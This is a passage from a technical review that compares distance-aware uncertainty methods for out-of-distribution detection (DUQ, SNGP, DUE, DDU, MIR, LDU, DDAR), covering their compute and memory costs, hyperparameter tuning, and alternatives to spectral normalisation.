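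SNGP's version of BERT avoids both problems by constraining only a single dense layer outside the blocks. Liu and colleagues used BERT-base, which has 12 blocks with six large weight matrices each, and they constrained none of these 72 matrices.

This change is easy to make, and it worked well for detecting requests outside an assistant's services. But the evidence is mostly about a new output layer on a pretrained network, with a limit on how much the layer before it can stretch distances. It doesn't show what happens when the whole transformer is constrained.

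### Starting from a finished model

All four methods require training, or at least fine-tuning, the network under the constraint. Applying spectral normalisation to an already trained network usually breaks it.

Suppose a convolution has a norm of 10 and c is 3, so the algorithm multiplies its weights by 0.3. During training, a batch normalisation layer after it would undo this scaling. In a finished network, that layer uses stored averages and doesn't undo the scaling, so the next layer receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. Shrinking the weights also can't restore a difference between inputs if the network has already learned to discard that difference.

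One can keep the feature extractor fixed and train only a new output layer. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* compares this with training the whole network, for its spectrally normalised version of DUQ. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

| OOD data | Ensemble | DUQ output layer on a pretrained extractor | DUQ trained as a whole |
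|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.887 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.908 |

The new output layer alone did about as well as the ensemble. Training the whole network added four to five points, though the size of this gain is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs.

One compromise is to fine-tune a pretrained network under the constraint. Liu and colleagues did this with BERT, and Charpentier and colleagues used DUE with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Both networks are small by 2026 standards. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, while large language models have hundreds of billions, so we can infer little from these results about whether the constraint would help such large models.

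Computing the norms would probably not be the main obstacle for a large language model. One round of power iteration takes less computation than training on one token, and a training batch can contain millions of tokens.

The greater risk is that the constraint damages what the model learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues left most of BERT unconstrained for this reason, and such damage matters more the more expensive the pretraining was. People who can use a model only through a company's interface can't apply the constraint at all, which is one reason researchers are interested in methods that need no retraining.

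### Training time

van Amersfoort and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. A softmax network took 21 seconds and DUQ without its gradient penalty took 27. With the penalty, DUQ took 103 seconds, almost the same as the 105 seconds for five softmax networks. DUQ therefore saves next to nothing in training compared with an ensemble of five.

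Postels and colleagues measured the time per image on a faster card, a V100, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50:

| Method | Training (ms) | Test (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |

Training takes about twice as long with SNGP or DDU as with softmax, and a little over three times as long with DUQ. Five softmax networks would take 5.7 ms per image. Postels and colleagues list the same times for DUE as for DDU and cite the DDU paper for both, so the DUE row looks like a copying error.

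According to Postels and colleagues, the overhead of the gradient penalty grows with the number of weights times the batch size, while that of spectral normalisation grows only with the number of weights. The penalty requires a second round of backpropagation over every image in the batch, and the intermediate results of the first round must stay in memory until the second is finished. Spectral normalisation works only on the weights, so its overhead does not depend on the batch size.

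The computation needed for the penalty and for ordinary training both grow with the number of weights times the batch size, so the penalty multiplies training time by a roughly constant factor whatever the batch size. Spectral normalisation adds a fixed amount of computation per step, about as much as passing one more image through the network. That would add less than 1% to the forward pass for a batch of 128 images, the size Postels and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and about 25% for a batch of four, their size for street scenes.

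By this estimate, spectral normalisation should barely have slowed CIFAR-10 training, but the measured training time doubled. One likely reason is that power iteration consists of many small operations, run one layer after another, which leave most of a graphics card idle. If so, much of the slowdown comes from the software and could be reduced.

Liu and colleagues estimate that power iteration takes even less computation, proportional to the sum of the layers' widths. This can't be right for dense layers, because multiplying a vector by the weight matrix takes one multiplication per weight, which is a million for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

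### Test time

For many users, prediction time matters more than training time, because a network trains once but may then process millions of images. All the single-pass methods predict quickly. Postels and colleagues found that SNGP was 22% slower than softmax and DDU 36% slower, a difference of about a tenth of a millisecond per image. They found DUQ no slower than softmax, although van Amersfoort and colleagues had found it 25% slower with their network. Even then, it was about four times faster than an ensemble of five.

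Monte Carlo dropout has the opposite profile. It adds nothing to training, but its ten passes made each prediction 14 times slower.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the single-pass methods attractive when latency is critical, but repeat the warning that their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices. Users with a strict time limit per image may have to accept this dependence, while those who process images overnight have less reason to.

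Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGP networks when resources permit, although this gives up the advantage of a single pass. An ensemble of ten, which takes ten times the computation of one SNGP network, raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 0.798 to 0.819 in the reverse direction. With SVHN, which is farther from the training data, the AUROC rose by 0.7 points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but fell by 0.8 points for those trained on CIFAR-100.

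### Memory and the number of classes

The timings above are all for ten classes, where every output layer is small compared with the network. With more classes, the methods differ enormously. The following table gives the approximate number of values each output layer has to store if the feature extractor produces 2,048 features, as a ResNet-50 does:

| Output layer | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
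|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 20,000 | 205,000 | 2 million |
| SNGP, 1,024 cosines | 2.6 million | 2.7 million | 3.6 million |
| DUE, one inducing point per class | 21,000 | 720,000 | 504 million |
| DUQ, centroids of length 512 | 10 million | 105 million | 1 billion |
| DDU | 21 million | 210 million | 2.1 billion |

The whole ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights.

SNGP uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so each new class adds only 1,024 weights. A separate matrix for each class would bring the total for 1,000 classes to more than 500 million stored values.

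DUQ adds a weight matrix for every class. The size of each matrix depends on the length of the centroids, which *probly* sets to 512, so each has 512 × 2,048 entries, or about a million. Training also has to store a gradient and usually a momentum value for each entry. With 1,000 classes and 32-bit numbers, the weights, gradients and momentum values take up about 12.6 gigabytes for the output layer alone. Shorter centroids would reduce this memory proportionally.

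DDU's covariance matrices are larger still, at 2.1 million distinct entries per class, but they need no gradients because DDU computes them after training. For 1,000 classes they take up about 8.4 gigabytes. They also slow down prediction, since computing the density under each Gaussian takes about 2,048² multiplications. That is 4.2 billion for 1,000 classes, roughly as many as the ResNet-50 needs to process the image.

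DUE needs very little memory for ten classes, but its memory use grows fastest as classes are added. Postels and colleagues set the number of inducing points equal to the number of classes. Under this rule, each class needs a covariance matrix with as many rows and columns as there are classes, so the total memory grows with the cube of the number of classes. Using fewer inducing points than classes would save memory but leave some classes without a point of their own near their features.

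Liu and colleagues say that later methods built on spectral normalisation, including DUE and DDU, are computationally prohibitive for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. This overstates the problem for DDU, which Mukhoti and colleagues ran on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. It needs a lot of memory there, but it fits on a large graphics card. DDU could also share one covariance matrix between all classes, as SNGP does. This would reduce the number of values from 2.1 billion to about 6 million, but DDU would no longer adjust for how much each class varies. SNGP's advantage here comes mainly from sharing a matrix, which makes its estimate of the variance cruder.

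Semantic segmentation multiplies the computation needed for prediction, because the output layer has to run at every position in the image. Postels and colleagues applied the same Gaussian process at each position, so the memory for its weights didn't grow. But with 1,024 cosines, the variance calculation takes about a million multiplications per position, or 4.2 billion for a feature map of 50 by 80 positions. They used 128 hidden dimensions for this task, and if that is the number of cosines, the total falls to about 66 million.

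### Whether the changes are minimal

Liu and colleagues describe SNGP as making "minimal changes" to a network's architecture, training and prediction. This description is fair for someone who already plans to train a residual network.

The description is less fair for someone with a trained VGG-16, who would need a new architecture, or with any other finished model, who would need to retrain it. It also leaves out the doubled training time that Postels and colleagues measured. They judge that SNGP, DUQ and DDU all fail to keep computation and memory minimal. Their criterion is strict because it rules out any extra computation or memory that grows with the number of weights, so adding one image per batch fails it just as a second round of backpropagation through the whole batch does.

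Spectral normalisation is easy to add, which may explain why it has spread to methods that don't measure distances. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) train a network to predict a probability distribution over the class probabilities, so that a wide distribution signals uncertainty. They apply spectral normalisation to the feature extractor and to one of the three small networks that follow it. They cite two benefits, both of which come from smoothness alone: more robust predictions, and outputs that don't grow too large, which removes the need for a separate penalty in the loss.

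## Choosing the hyperparameters without out-of-distribution data

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as DUQ's penalty weight λ or the spectral norm bound c in the other three methods. The usual procedure is to train a network with each candidate value and keep the value that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is training data held back for this purpose. This works badly for a distance constraint, because the constraint is meant to improve OOD detection, which accuracy doesn't measure. Where the constraint lowers accuracy, the usual procedure selects the weakest constraint tried.

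Likelihood, the probability the model gives to the correct labels, has the same problem. The DUE paper (van Amersfoort et al.) points out that likelihood measures uncertainty only on familiar data, so it can't show whether features have collapsed.

Tuning the hyperparameters on OOD data would require a representative sample of the OOD inputs the model will meet. The DUQ paper gives as examples an unusually difficult traffic situation and an MRI scan that shows a new disease. Nobody has such a sample in advance, and anyone who did could train an ordinary classifier on it instead.

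### The settings that each method adds

| Method | Setting | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Penalty weight λ | 0.05 for FashionMNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 1 for two moons |
| DUQ | Length scale | 0.1 for images, 0.3 for two moons |
| DUQ | Centroid momentum | 0.999 for images, 0.99 for two moons |
| DUQ | Centroid size | 256 for FashionMNIST, 512 for CIFAR-10 |
| SNGP | Spectral norm bound c | 6 for images |
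| SNGP | Number of random cosines | 1,024 for images |
| SNGP | Kernel amplitude | Fitted on held-out familiar data |
| SNGP | Ridge term | 1 in the simplest formula |
| DUE | Spectral norm bound c | 3 for CIFAR-10, 0.95 for toy problems and regression |
| DUE | Number of inducing points | 10 for CIFAR-10, 100 for the infant-treatment data |
| DUE | Kernel | RBF, or Matérn for the infant-treatment data |
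| DDU | Spectral norm bound c | 3 for Dirty-MNIST |
| DDU | Gaussians | One per class, computed from the training features |

Like an RBF kernel, a Matérn kernel decreases with distance, but it allows rougher functions. DUE also has a length scale, but learns it during training.

SNGP's ridge term controls how strongly the output weights shrink towards zero. Liu and colleagues use τ for the variance of these weights in one formula and for the inverse variance in another, so the two formulas agree only when τ is 1.

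Liu and colleagues fit the kernel amplitude by minimising the logarithmic loss on a small held-out set. In-distribution data are suitable for this because the amplitude mainly affects calibration. They found that the amplitude generally made little difference to OOD detection, probably because multiplying all the variances by the same constant does not change their order.

That explanation holds exactly for a score based on variance alone, but SNGP's usual score also depends on the logits. Suppose one input has a logit difference of 2 and a variance of 0.1, and another has a difference of 4 and a variance of 2. SNGP's formula rescales the differences to 1.96 and 2.99, so the first input is more uncertain. If both variances are ten times larger, the rescaled differences are 1.69 and 1.34, so the second input is more uncertain. The amplitude can therefore matter, even if it rarely did in their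 experiments.

DDU has the fewest hyperparameters to choose, which Mukhoti and colleagues present as an advantage over DUQ and SNGP. A user who wants to flag OOD images still has to choose a density threshold. Mukhoti and colleagues set it from the densities of the training images, apparently so that 99% of them are accepted as in-distribution. This needs no OOD data, but networks usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, so the threshold will probably flag more than 1% of new in-distribution images. Setting the threshold on held-out in-distribution images would avoid this.

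### Choosing the length scale by accuracy

To choose DUQ's length scale, van Amersfoort and colleagues turned off the gradient penalty (λ = 0) and tried length scales up to 1. They kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which was 0.1 on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that this value may not be the best for OOD detection.

Validation accuracy is probably a weak guide to choosing the length scale. DUQ's kernel depends only on the ratio between an input's distance from the centroid and the length scale. Doubling both the length scale and the weight matrices doubles the distances and leaves every kernel value unchanged, so a network can represent the same functions at any length scale. The length scale still affects which solution training finds, because it changes where training starts and how much the penalty on large weights interferes. Validation accuracy doesn't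 measure how that solution treats unfamiliar inputs.

On the two-moons problem, the length scale had no effect on accuracy, but van Amersfoort and colleagues needed a value between 0.05 and 0.5 to get good uncertainty estimates. They could see this by plotting the uncertainty over the whole input space, which is possible in two dimensions but not for images.

The length scale chosen at λ = 0 may also not be the best one when the penalty is on. Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but with ten length scales and seven values of λ there are 70 to test.

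### Choosing λ with a third dataset

Van Amersfoort and colleagues didn't use accuracy to choose λ, because they expected the penalty to reduce it. They also ruled out MNIST, the OOD dataset in their FashionMNIST test, since tuning on it would have given DUQ an unfair advantage. They used the letters of NotMNIST instead, and chose the λ that best separated those from clothing. They trained five networks for each value, with these means and standard deviations:

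| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.933 ± 0.009 | 0.948 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.946 ± 0.018 | 0.955 ± 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% ± 0.1 | 0.938 ± 0.0018 | 0.948 ± 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% ± 0.1 | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 0.944 ± 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% ± 0.1 | 0.944 ± 0.013 | 0.941 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 0.946 ± 0.014 | 0.932 ± 0.009 |
| 1 | 91.9% ± 0.1 | 0.945 ± 0.018 | 0.934 ± 0.006 |

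The deviation of 0.0018 is about a tenth of the others in its column and may be a misprint.

They conclude that the rule is reasonable because the best value for NotMNIST is also the best for MNIST. But two values, 0.05 and 0.5, tie for the best AUROC on NotMNIST, at 0.946. On MNIST, 0.05 gives the highest AUROC in the table and 0.5 gives the lowest. The NotMNIST results alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

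The rest of the table doesn't support the rule either. From λ = 0.2 upwards, the NotMNIST results are almost constant, while the MNIST results mostly fall. Across all seven values of λ, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.37. This provides no evidence that results on one dataset predict results on the other, though there are too few points, and they are too noisy, to show that the two datasets need opposite settings.

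The sweep gives better evidence that a strong penalty does harm on this task than that a weak one helps. Raising λ from 0 to 0.05 improves the MNIST AUROC by 0.007. With five runs each, the standard error of this difference is about 0.0036, so the gain is just under two standard errors, and 0.05 is also the best of six penalty weights. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the AUROC by 0.014, more than four standard errors, and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, about five standard errors.

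This should have been an easy case for a third dataset, because letters and digits are both simple greyscale symbols. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that one can't generally rely on such a dataset to predict results on another. The warning matters more for a user who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect.

### Choosing λ by the network's own mistakes

For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ without extra data. For each λ, they split the validation images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then calculated the AUROC for separating the two groups by uncertainty. They picked the λ with the highest AUROC.

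They report that this also led to good OOD detection. The chosen λ of 0.5 gave the 6.6-point gain on SVHN over λ = 0 reported earlier, which is large relative to the variation between runs. The rule also allowed the one-point loss of accuracy, whereas Postels and colleagues chose by validation loss and ended up with no regularisation penalty.

However, van Amersfoort and colleagues published results for only these two values of λ, and only for SVHN. The rule picked the better of the two, but without results for the other values, we can't tell whether it picked the best one or how closely its ranking of the values matches their ranking by OOD detection.

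It isn't obvious why the match should be close. Many mistakes on CIFAR-10 come from ambiguous images, and van Amersfoort and colleagues note that 32 by 32 pixels aren't enough to tell some of the dogs from the cats. Uncertainty about these images is aleatoric, while OOD detection needs epistemic uncertainty. The rule may work for DUQ because a single kernel value represents both. If the penalty stops images from piling up at the centroids, both ambiguous and unfamiliar images can get lower values.

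That explanation is a guess, and it wouldn't apply to DDU. DDU's density isn't meant to reflect how ambiguous an input is, but choosing c by how well the density predicts mistakes would favour values that make it do so.

The rule also needs the network to make enough mistakes on the validation set. A CIFAR-10 network with 94% accuracy makes about 600 on 10,000 images. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.008 in this case. A network with 99.5% accuracy makes only 50 mistakes, and the standard error grows to about 0.03, which is too large to distinguish between most values of λ.

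### Choosing the tightest bound that keeps accuracy

DUE follows SNGP's recommendation to choose the lowest spectral normalisation bound c that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy. This rule avoids the bias towards weak constraints because it selects the tighter of two bounds that give the same accuracy.

An ablation by Mukhoti and colleagues shows why that preference can matter. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation and used feature density to detect OOD images:

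| Training data | Spectral normalisation | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 95.98% | 0.961 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 95.97% | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 80.26% | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 80.98% | 0.875 | 0.831 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is practically identical with and without spectral normalisation, so picking the setting with the highest accuracy would amount to picking at random. Picking the tightest bound that doesn't reduce accuracy would mean using spectral normalisation, which gains 1.8 points on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised accuracy, so either rule would have led to it. Accuracy and detection therefore conflict less here than with DUQ's penalty.

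But the rule assumes that a tighter bound improves detection, and the link between the two is weak and inconsistent in the experiments described earlier. If detection is best with a moderate bound, the rule will still select a tighter one whenever that doesn't reduce accuracy.

The value of c that this rule gives also depends on how precisely one measures the loss in accuracy. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues held back 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images. At an accuracy of 95.6%, the sampling error on that many images is about 0.2 percentage points, so one can't reliably detect a loss of 0.3 points from a single run. Averaging over many runs would reveal it and lead to a looser bound.

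The finished DUE model was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than a plain Wide ResNet (95.6% against 96.2%), a clear difference given standard errors of at most 0.04. DUE also replaces the output layer, so this doesn't show that the bound caused the drop in accuracy.

The image networks described so far had bounds between 3 and 7, far too loose for the theorem to guarantee sensitivity. Tuning on validation data evidently doesn't produce bounds tight enough for that guarantee.

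### Training choices that matter as much as the constraint

Some of the settings that affect detection most are unrelated to the constraint. Charpentier and colleagues tested several of them, mostly with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

**Separate learning rates.** The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Charpentier and colleagues tried different rates for the feature extractor and the output layer, and report better results for both DUE and NatPN. They settled on 0.0001 for both parts of one method, and on 0.00001 for the extractor and 0.005 for the output layer of the other. Their text and table disagree about which method got which pair. Either way, one method ended up with a single shared rate, so separate rates don't seem to be necessary in general. The original DUE experiments also used one set of optimiser settings throughout.

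**Joint or sequential training.** Charpentier and colleagues trained a pretrained extractor either jointly with the output layer or sequentially, with the extractor frozen. The following AUROCs are averages over five OOD datasets, using the epistemic score for NatPN and the entropy of the prediction for DUE:

| Method | Training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NatPN | Sequential | 0.535 |
| NatPN | Joint | 0.639 |
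| NatPN | Joint, after resetting the extractor's last layer | 0.690 |
| DUE | Sequential | 0.748 |
| DUE | Joint | 0.747 |

Charpentier and colleagues recommend joint training for deterministic methods in general, but the results support this only for NatPN. In their appendix, they describe DUE as insensitive to whether training is joint.

One of the five datasets also inflates NatPN's averages. It consists of house numbers with pixel values far outside the normal range, and every version detected these perfectly. Without it, NatPN's average is 0.549 with joint training and 0.419 with sequential training. The second score is worse than guessing because the sequentially trained version rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than the test images. Yet that version had the higher accuracy, 72.0% against 71.1%, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

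A more flexible model of the feature density raised NatPN's average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.510 to 0.729. Accuracy rose by only half a point, so it barely reflected the improvement.

Increasing the number of features, which Charpentier and colleagues call the latent dimension, generally gave similar or better accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, especially for NatPN. But on the Camelyon tissue images, too many features made NatPN's training numerically unstable and worsened its OOD detection. DUE was less sensitive to the number of features. Its developers kept all 640 features of their Wide ResNet because they thought that the 25 features of an earlier model increased the risk of collapse.

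In a Gaussian process, the kernel sets the prior, which is what the model assumes before it sees any data. Charpentier and colleagues tried five kernels with DUE on CIFAR-100, and the average AUROC stayed between 0.757 and 0.762, with a standard deviation of about 0.012 between runs. On Camelyon it stayed between 0.585 and 0.591. Changing the strength of the prior in NatPN did not consistently improve results either. A user can therefore probably leave the kernel at its default.

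### What a search costs

The published figures for DUQ allow a rough estimate. Suppose someone repeats the FashionMNIST sweep, with its seven values of λ and five runs per value, on the CIFAR-10 network, which trains for 75 epochs. Nobody reports having run exactly this search, so the numbers are only illustrative.

At the speeds given earlier, the five runs without a penalty take 2.8 hours in total, at 27 seconds per epoch, and the 30 runs with a penalty take 64.4 hours, at 103 seconds per epoch. The whole search takes about 67 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.44 hours for a single softmax network. In the time the search takes, one could train about 150 softmax networks, or 30 ensembles of five. A newer card would shorten all these times without much changing the ratio of search time to training time for a softmax network.

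An ensemble adds only one hyperparameter, the number of members, and adding members rarely makes results worse. But an ensemble makes every prediction slower, while a single network's hyperparameter search is done only once.

Searching for c takes much less extra time. On the same kind of card, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 107 seconds per epoch for DUE and 103 for a plain Wide ResNet. At that rate, a search with 35 runs would take about as long as training 36 plain networks. It would take as long as training about 70 if each run took twice as long as training a plain network, as Postels and colleagues found for SNGP and DDU.

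There are several ways to make the search for λ cheaper, each with its own risk:

- **One run per value** cuts the time to 13 hours. If results vary between runs as they did in the sweep, and follow a normal distribution, a single pair of runs would put λ = 0 ahead of 0.05 on MNIST about one time in five. On CIFAR-10, where the penalty made a larger difference, the same mistake would happen about 3% of the time.
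- **Fewer values** can miss the useful range. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the NotMNIST rule would have chosen 0.5, which detects MNIST worse than no penalty at all.
- **Fewer epochs** may test the wrong network. DUQ's learning rate falls after epochs 25 and 50, so a search that stops at 25 compares networks that have never trained at the lower rates.
- **A smaller task** may have a different optimum. The chosen λ was ten times larger for CIFAR-10 than for FashionMNIST.

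The easiest option is to copy a published value. Mukhoti and colleagues took the DUQ and SNGP settings in their comparison from the original papers, so they used a λ tuned for a ResNet-18 with four other architectures, including the Wide ResNet. Many users would do the same, but DUQ's low scores in that comparison may partly reflect a penalty weight that didn't suit the network.

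## Ways to avoid or replace the distance constraint

Constraining distances requires residual connections, slows training and adds a hyperparameter that is hard to tune. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's exact bi-Lipschitz network makes the constraint stricter and these drawbacks worse. Other researchers drop the constraint and either prevent feature collapse in another way or use features from a layer where it hasn't happened yet.

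### Rebuilding the input from the features

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, attach a decoder to the classifier. This is a second network D that tries to reconstruct the input x from the features z of a chosen layer. The training loss becomes

L = L_classification + λ · MSE(x, D(z))

where MSE is the mean squared error over the pixels. Later papers call the method MIR.

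If two images have the same features, the decoder returns the same output for both. The output with the lowest total squared error is their average, which leaves each image with a squared error of a quarter of the squared distance between them. For two images 10 apart in pixel distance, that is 25 each, and the network can lower the error further only by giving them different features.

MIR needs no residual connections and works for tasks other than classification. It also trains faster than the distance-preserving methods. In the 2022 comparison, Postels and colleagues measured 1.34 ms per training image for MIR, 18% more than for a plain network but little more than half the time DDU and SNGP took. But the user has to design a decoder, set λ and choose which layer the decoder uses. The last layer of the ResNet-18 in the 2020 experiments had only ten dimensions, too few to rebuild an image,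 so the decoder used layer 19.

MIR's reconstruction loss is mean squared error, which is itself a pixel distance, so Postels and colleagues are only half right to count it as an advantage that reconstruction doesn't rely on a distance between inputs. MIR does not, however, constrain how far apart the features end up. In the toy problem with an irrelevant reading, a decoder can recover x₂ from the features (x₁, 0.001x₂) by multiplying the second feature by 1,000. A reading of 1,000 then moves the features by just 1, which an RBF kernel could easily miss. MIR therefore scores inputs with Gaussian densities, which measure each direction relative to its own spread, so the reading is still a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

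In the original experiments, a larger λ helped a digit classifier detect images of clothing and a house-number classifier detect STL-10 photographs. Most of the benefit came at values of λ too small to reduce accuracy noticeably. In the 2022 comparison on CIFAR-10, MIR had an AUROC of 0.916 for SVHN and 0.840 for CIFAR-100. SNGP was slightly better on both, and DUQ was clearly worse.

MIR also responded most predictably to its hyperparameter. On rotated digits, regularisation strength had a correlation of 0.76 (Pearson) and 0.96 (rank) with rAULC, which measures how well uncertainty ranks right and wrong predictions. This positive correlation was stronger than for any distance-preserving method. But MIR's rAULC was lower than plain softmax entropy's on all four larger tests, by 0.01 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and by 0.20 on the simulated street scenes.

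Later work casts doubt on whether reconstruction prevents collapse. In toy problems, Charpentier and colleagues found that features which don't help to separate the classes could still collapse completely, whereas residual connections largely prevented this. On real images, stronger reconstruction made a digit classifier more accurate on coloured digits, but there was no such benefit on CIFAR-100. They conclude that reconstruction fails to improve OOD detection.

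The coloured digits suggest why. Every training digit is white on black, so a decoder that always outputs white digits can reconstruct them from features that don't encode colour, with no increase in loss. A yellow 3 can then have the same features as a white one. More generally, the increase in loss from discarding a property depends on how much that property varies in the training data, but an OOD input may differ in a property that never varied there.

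### Whether a small Lipschitz constant causes collapse

A more radical objection is that the constraint itself produces collapse. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, base it on a theorem about the concentration of random variables. Let X be a vector of independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let f be a function with a single number as its output and a Lipschitz constant of K. Then for every t > 0,

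P( |f(X) − E f(X)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2K²σ²) )

With σ = 1, at most 2.2% of inputs have an output more than 3 away from the mean when K = 1, and at most about 3 in 100 million do when K = 0.5. Franchi and colleagues infer that a smaller K draws the data closer to their mean and so increases feature collapse. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) repeat the theorem and the inference in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*.

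The theorem is correct, but the inference fails because reducing the scale of the outputs is not the same as collapsing them. Halving every output of f halves K and brings the outputs closer together, but distinct outputs stay distinct. A detector that measures distances relative to the spread of the training features would give the same scores before and after the halving.

The theorem also covers only one output at a time, whereas features are vectors. For example, a function that copies a vector of 3,072 standard normal variables has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Consistent with the theorem, each output coordinate stays within 3 of its mean about 99.7% of the time. But two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, and so are their copies.

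If the lower-bound constant L₁ is 0.5, the features of those two inputs must be at least 39 apart, whatever the upper bound is. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because no continuous function from two or more dimensions to a single number can satisfy the lower bound. The argument therefore doesn't apply to methods that actually enforce both bounds.

The argument is no stronger against SNGP, DUE and DDU. Their lower bound isn't guaranteed on images, but their upper bounds on images are enormous, so these networks aren't examples of a small Lipschitz constant either. A large constant also doesn't prevent collapse. For example, the function 1000x₁ has a constant of 1,000 but ignores x₂.

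In Franchi and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, adding a Lipschitz constraint to a plain ResNet-18 raised its AUROC from 0.803 to 0.840, which also counts against the argument.

### Learned prototypes

LDU, a method from Franchi and colleagues, replaces the constraint with a layer of prototypes, which are trainable reference vectors in feature space. The layer computes the cosine similarity between the features and each prototype, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For features (3, 4) and a prototype (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6, and the layer outputs exp(−0.6), or 0.55. A linear layer then classifies the image from the outputs for all the prototypes.

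LDU adds three terms to the loss to shape this layer. One pushes the prototypes apart, and another discourages the network from relying on a single prototype. The third trains a small additional network to predict the classification loss for each image, and LDU uses this prediction as its uncertainty score.

LDU adds little computation. For semantic segmentation, training took 7% longer than with a plain network, and prediction took no longer. The Lipschitz constraint also hurt results most in segmentation. On MUAD, a set of synthetic street scenes, the constraint lowered the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 68.9% to 54.0%, while LDU reached 69.3%. The AUROC for pixels of unfamiliar objects was 0.862 for the plain network, 0.842 with the constraint and 0.882 with LDU.

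DDAR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, feeds the prototype outputs into DUQ's kernels and centroids and leaves out the gradient penalty. Both papers tested their method against several distance-preserving ones, with SVHN as the OOD data. The AUROCs are comparable only within a column:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Franchi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues |
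|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.803 | 0.928 | 0.763 |
| Ensemble | 0.851 | 0.947 | 0.832 |
| DUQ | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.777 |
| SNGP | 0.845 | 0.940 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.820 | 0.936 | 0.826 |
| MIR | 0.757 | 0.912 | 0.788 |
| LDU | 0.872 | 0.945 | 0.822 |
| DDAR | not tested | 0.949 | 0.829 |

LDU's lead of 2.7 points over SNGP in the first column depends on its settings. The table shows LDU's AUROC with 128 prototypes. With 32 it was 0.813, lower than with 16 (0.848), so Franchi and colleagues overstate the pattern when they say that detection improves with the number of prototypes. Three of the five values they tried for λ, the weight on the extra losses, gave a lower AUROC than SNGP's. All the networks in this test were only 88% to 90% accurate, whereas about 95% is usual on CIFAR-10. In the better-trained networks of Zhang and colleagues, LDU led SNGP by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10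 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

DDAR is a more direct test of replacing the gradient penalty because it keeps DUQ's output layer. It beat DUQ by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 points on CIFAR-100. On requests to a digital assistant, its AUROC was 0.969, the same as SNGP's and higher than DUQ's 0.917. Its 0.8-point lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100 could be chance, since SNGP's score varied by 1.9 points between runs. DDAR is also sensitive to λ, and it scored below SNGP at three of the five values tested on CIFAR-100.

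Zhang and colleagues present DDAR as independent of the architecture. The method does not require residual connections, but they tested it on networks that have them, including BERT. They describe the CIFAR backbone as the small fully connected network from the two-moons problem, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 96%. The loss term meant to keep prototypes apart also appears to be wrong, because as printed it is lowest when all of them point in the same direction.

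Neither method guarantees that different inputs have different features. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the features (3, 4) and (30, 40) produce identical outputs however many prototypes there are. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out overlap between in-distribution and OOD features. Zhang and colleagues call their representation distance-preserving, but they derive this only from an upper bound, which a constant function also satisfies.

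LDU's score has a further weakness, because it learns from the network's errors on training data. On the two-moons dataset, it gave high uncertainty between the crescents and low uncertainty far away from them, as an ordinary classifier does. Franchi and colleagues corrected this with a second round of training on artificial outliers. They report no such problem on their image tasks, but the example shows that a score trained to predict errors can miss inputs unlike the training data.

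### Normalising the length of features

A much smaller change is to divide each feature vector by its length, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Without normalisation, a network can lower its training loss just by making its features longer. Normalisation prevents this and adds no hyperparameter.

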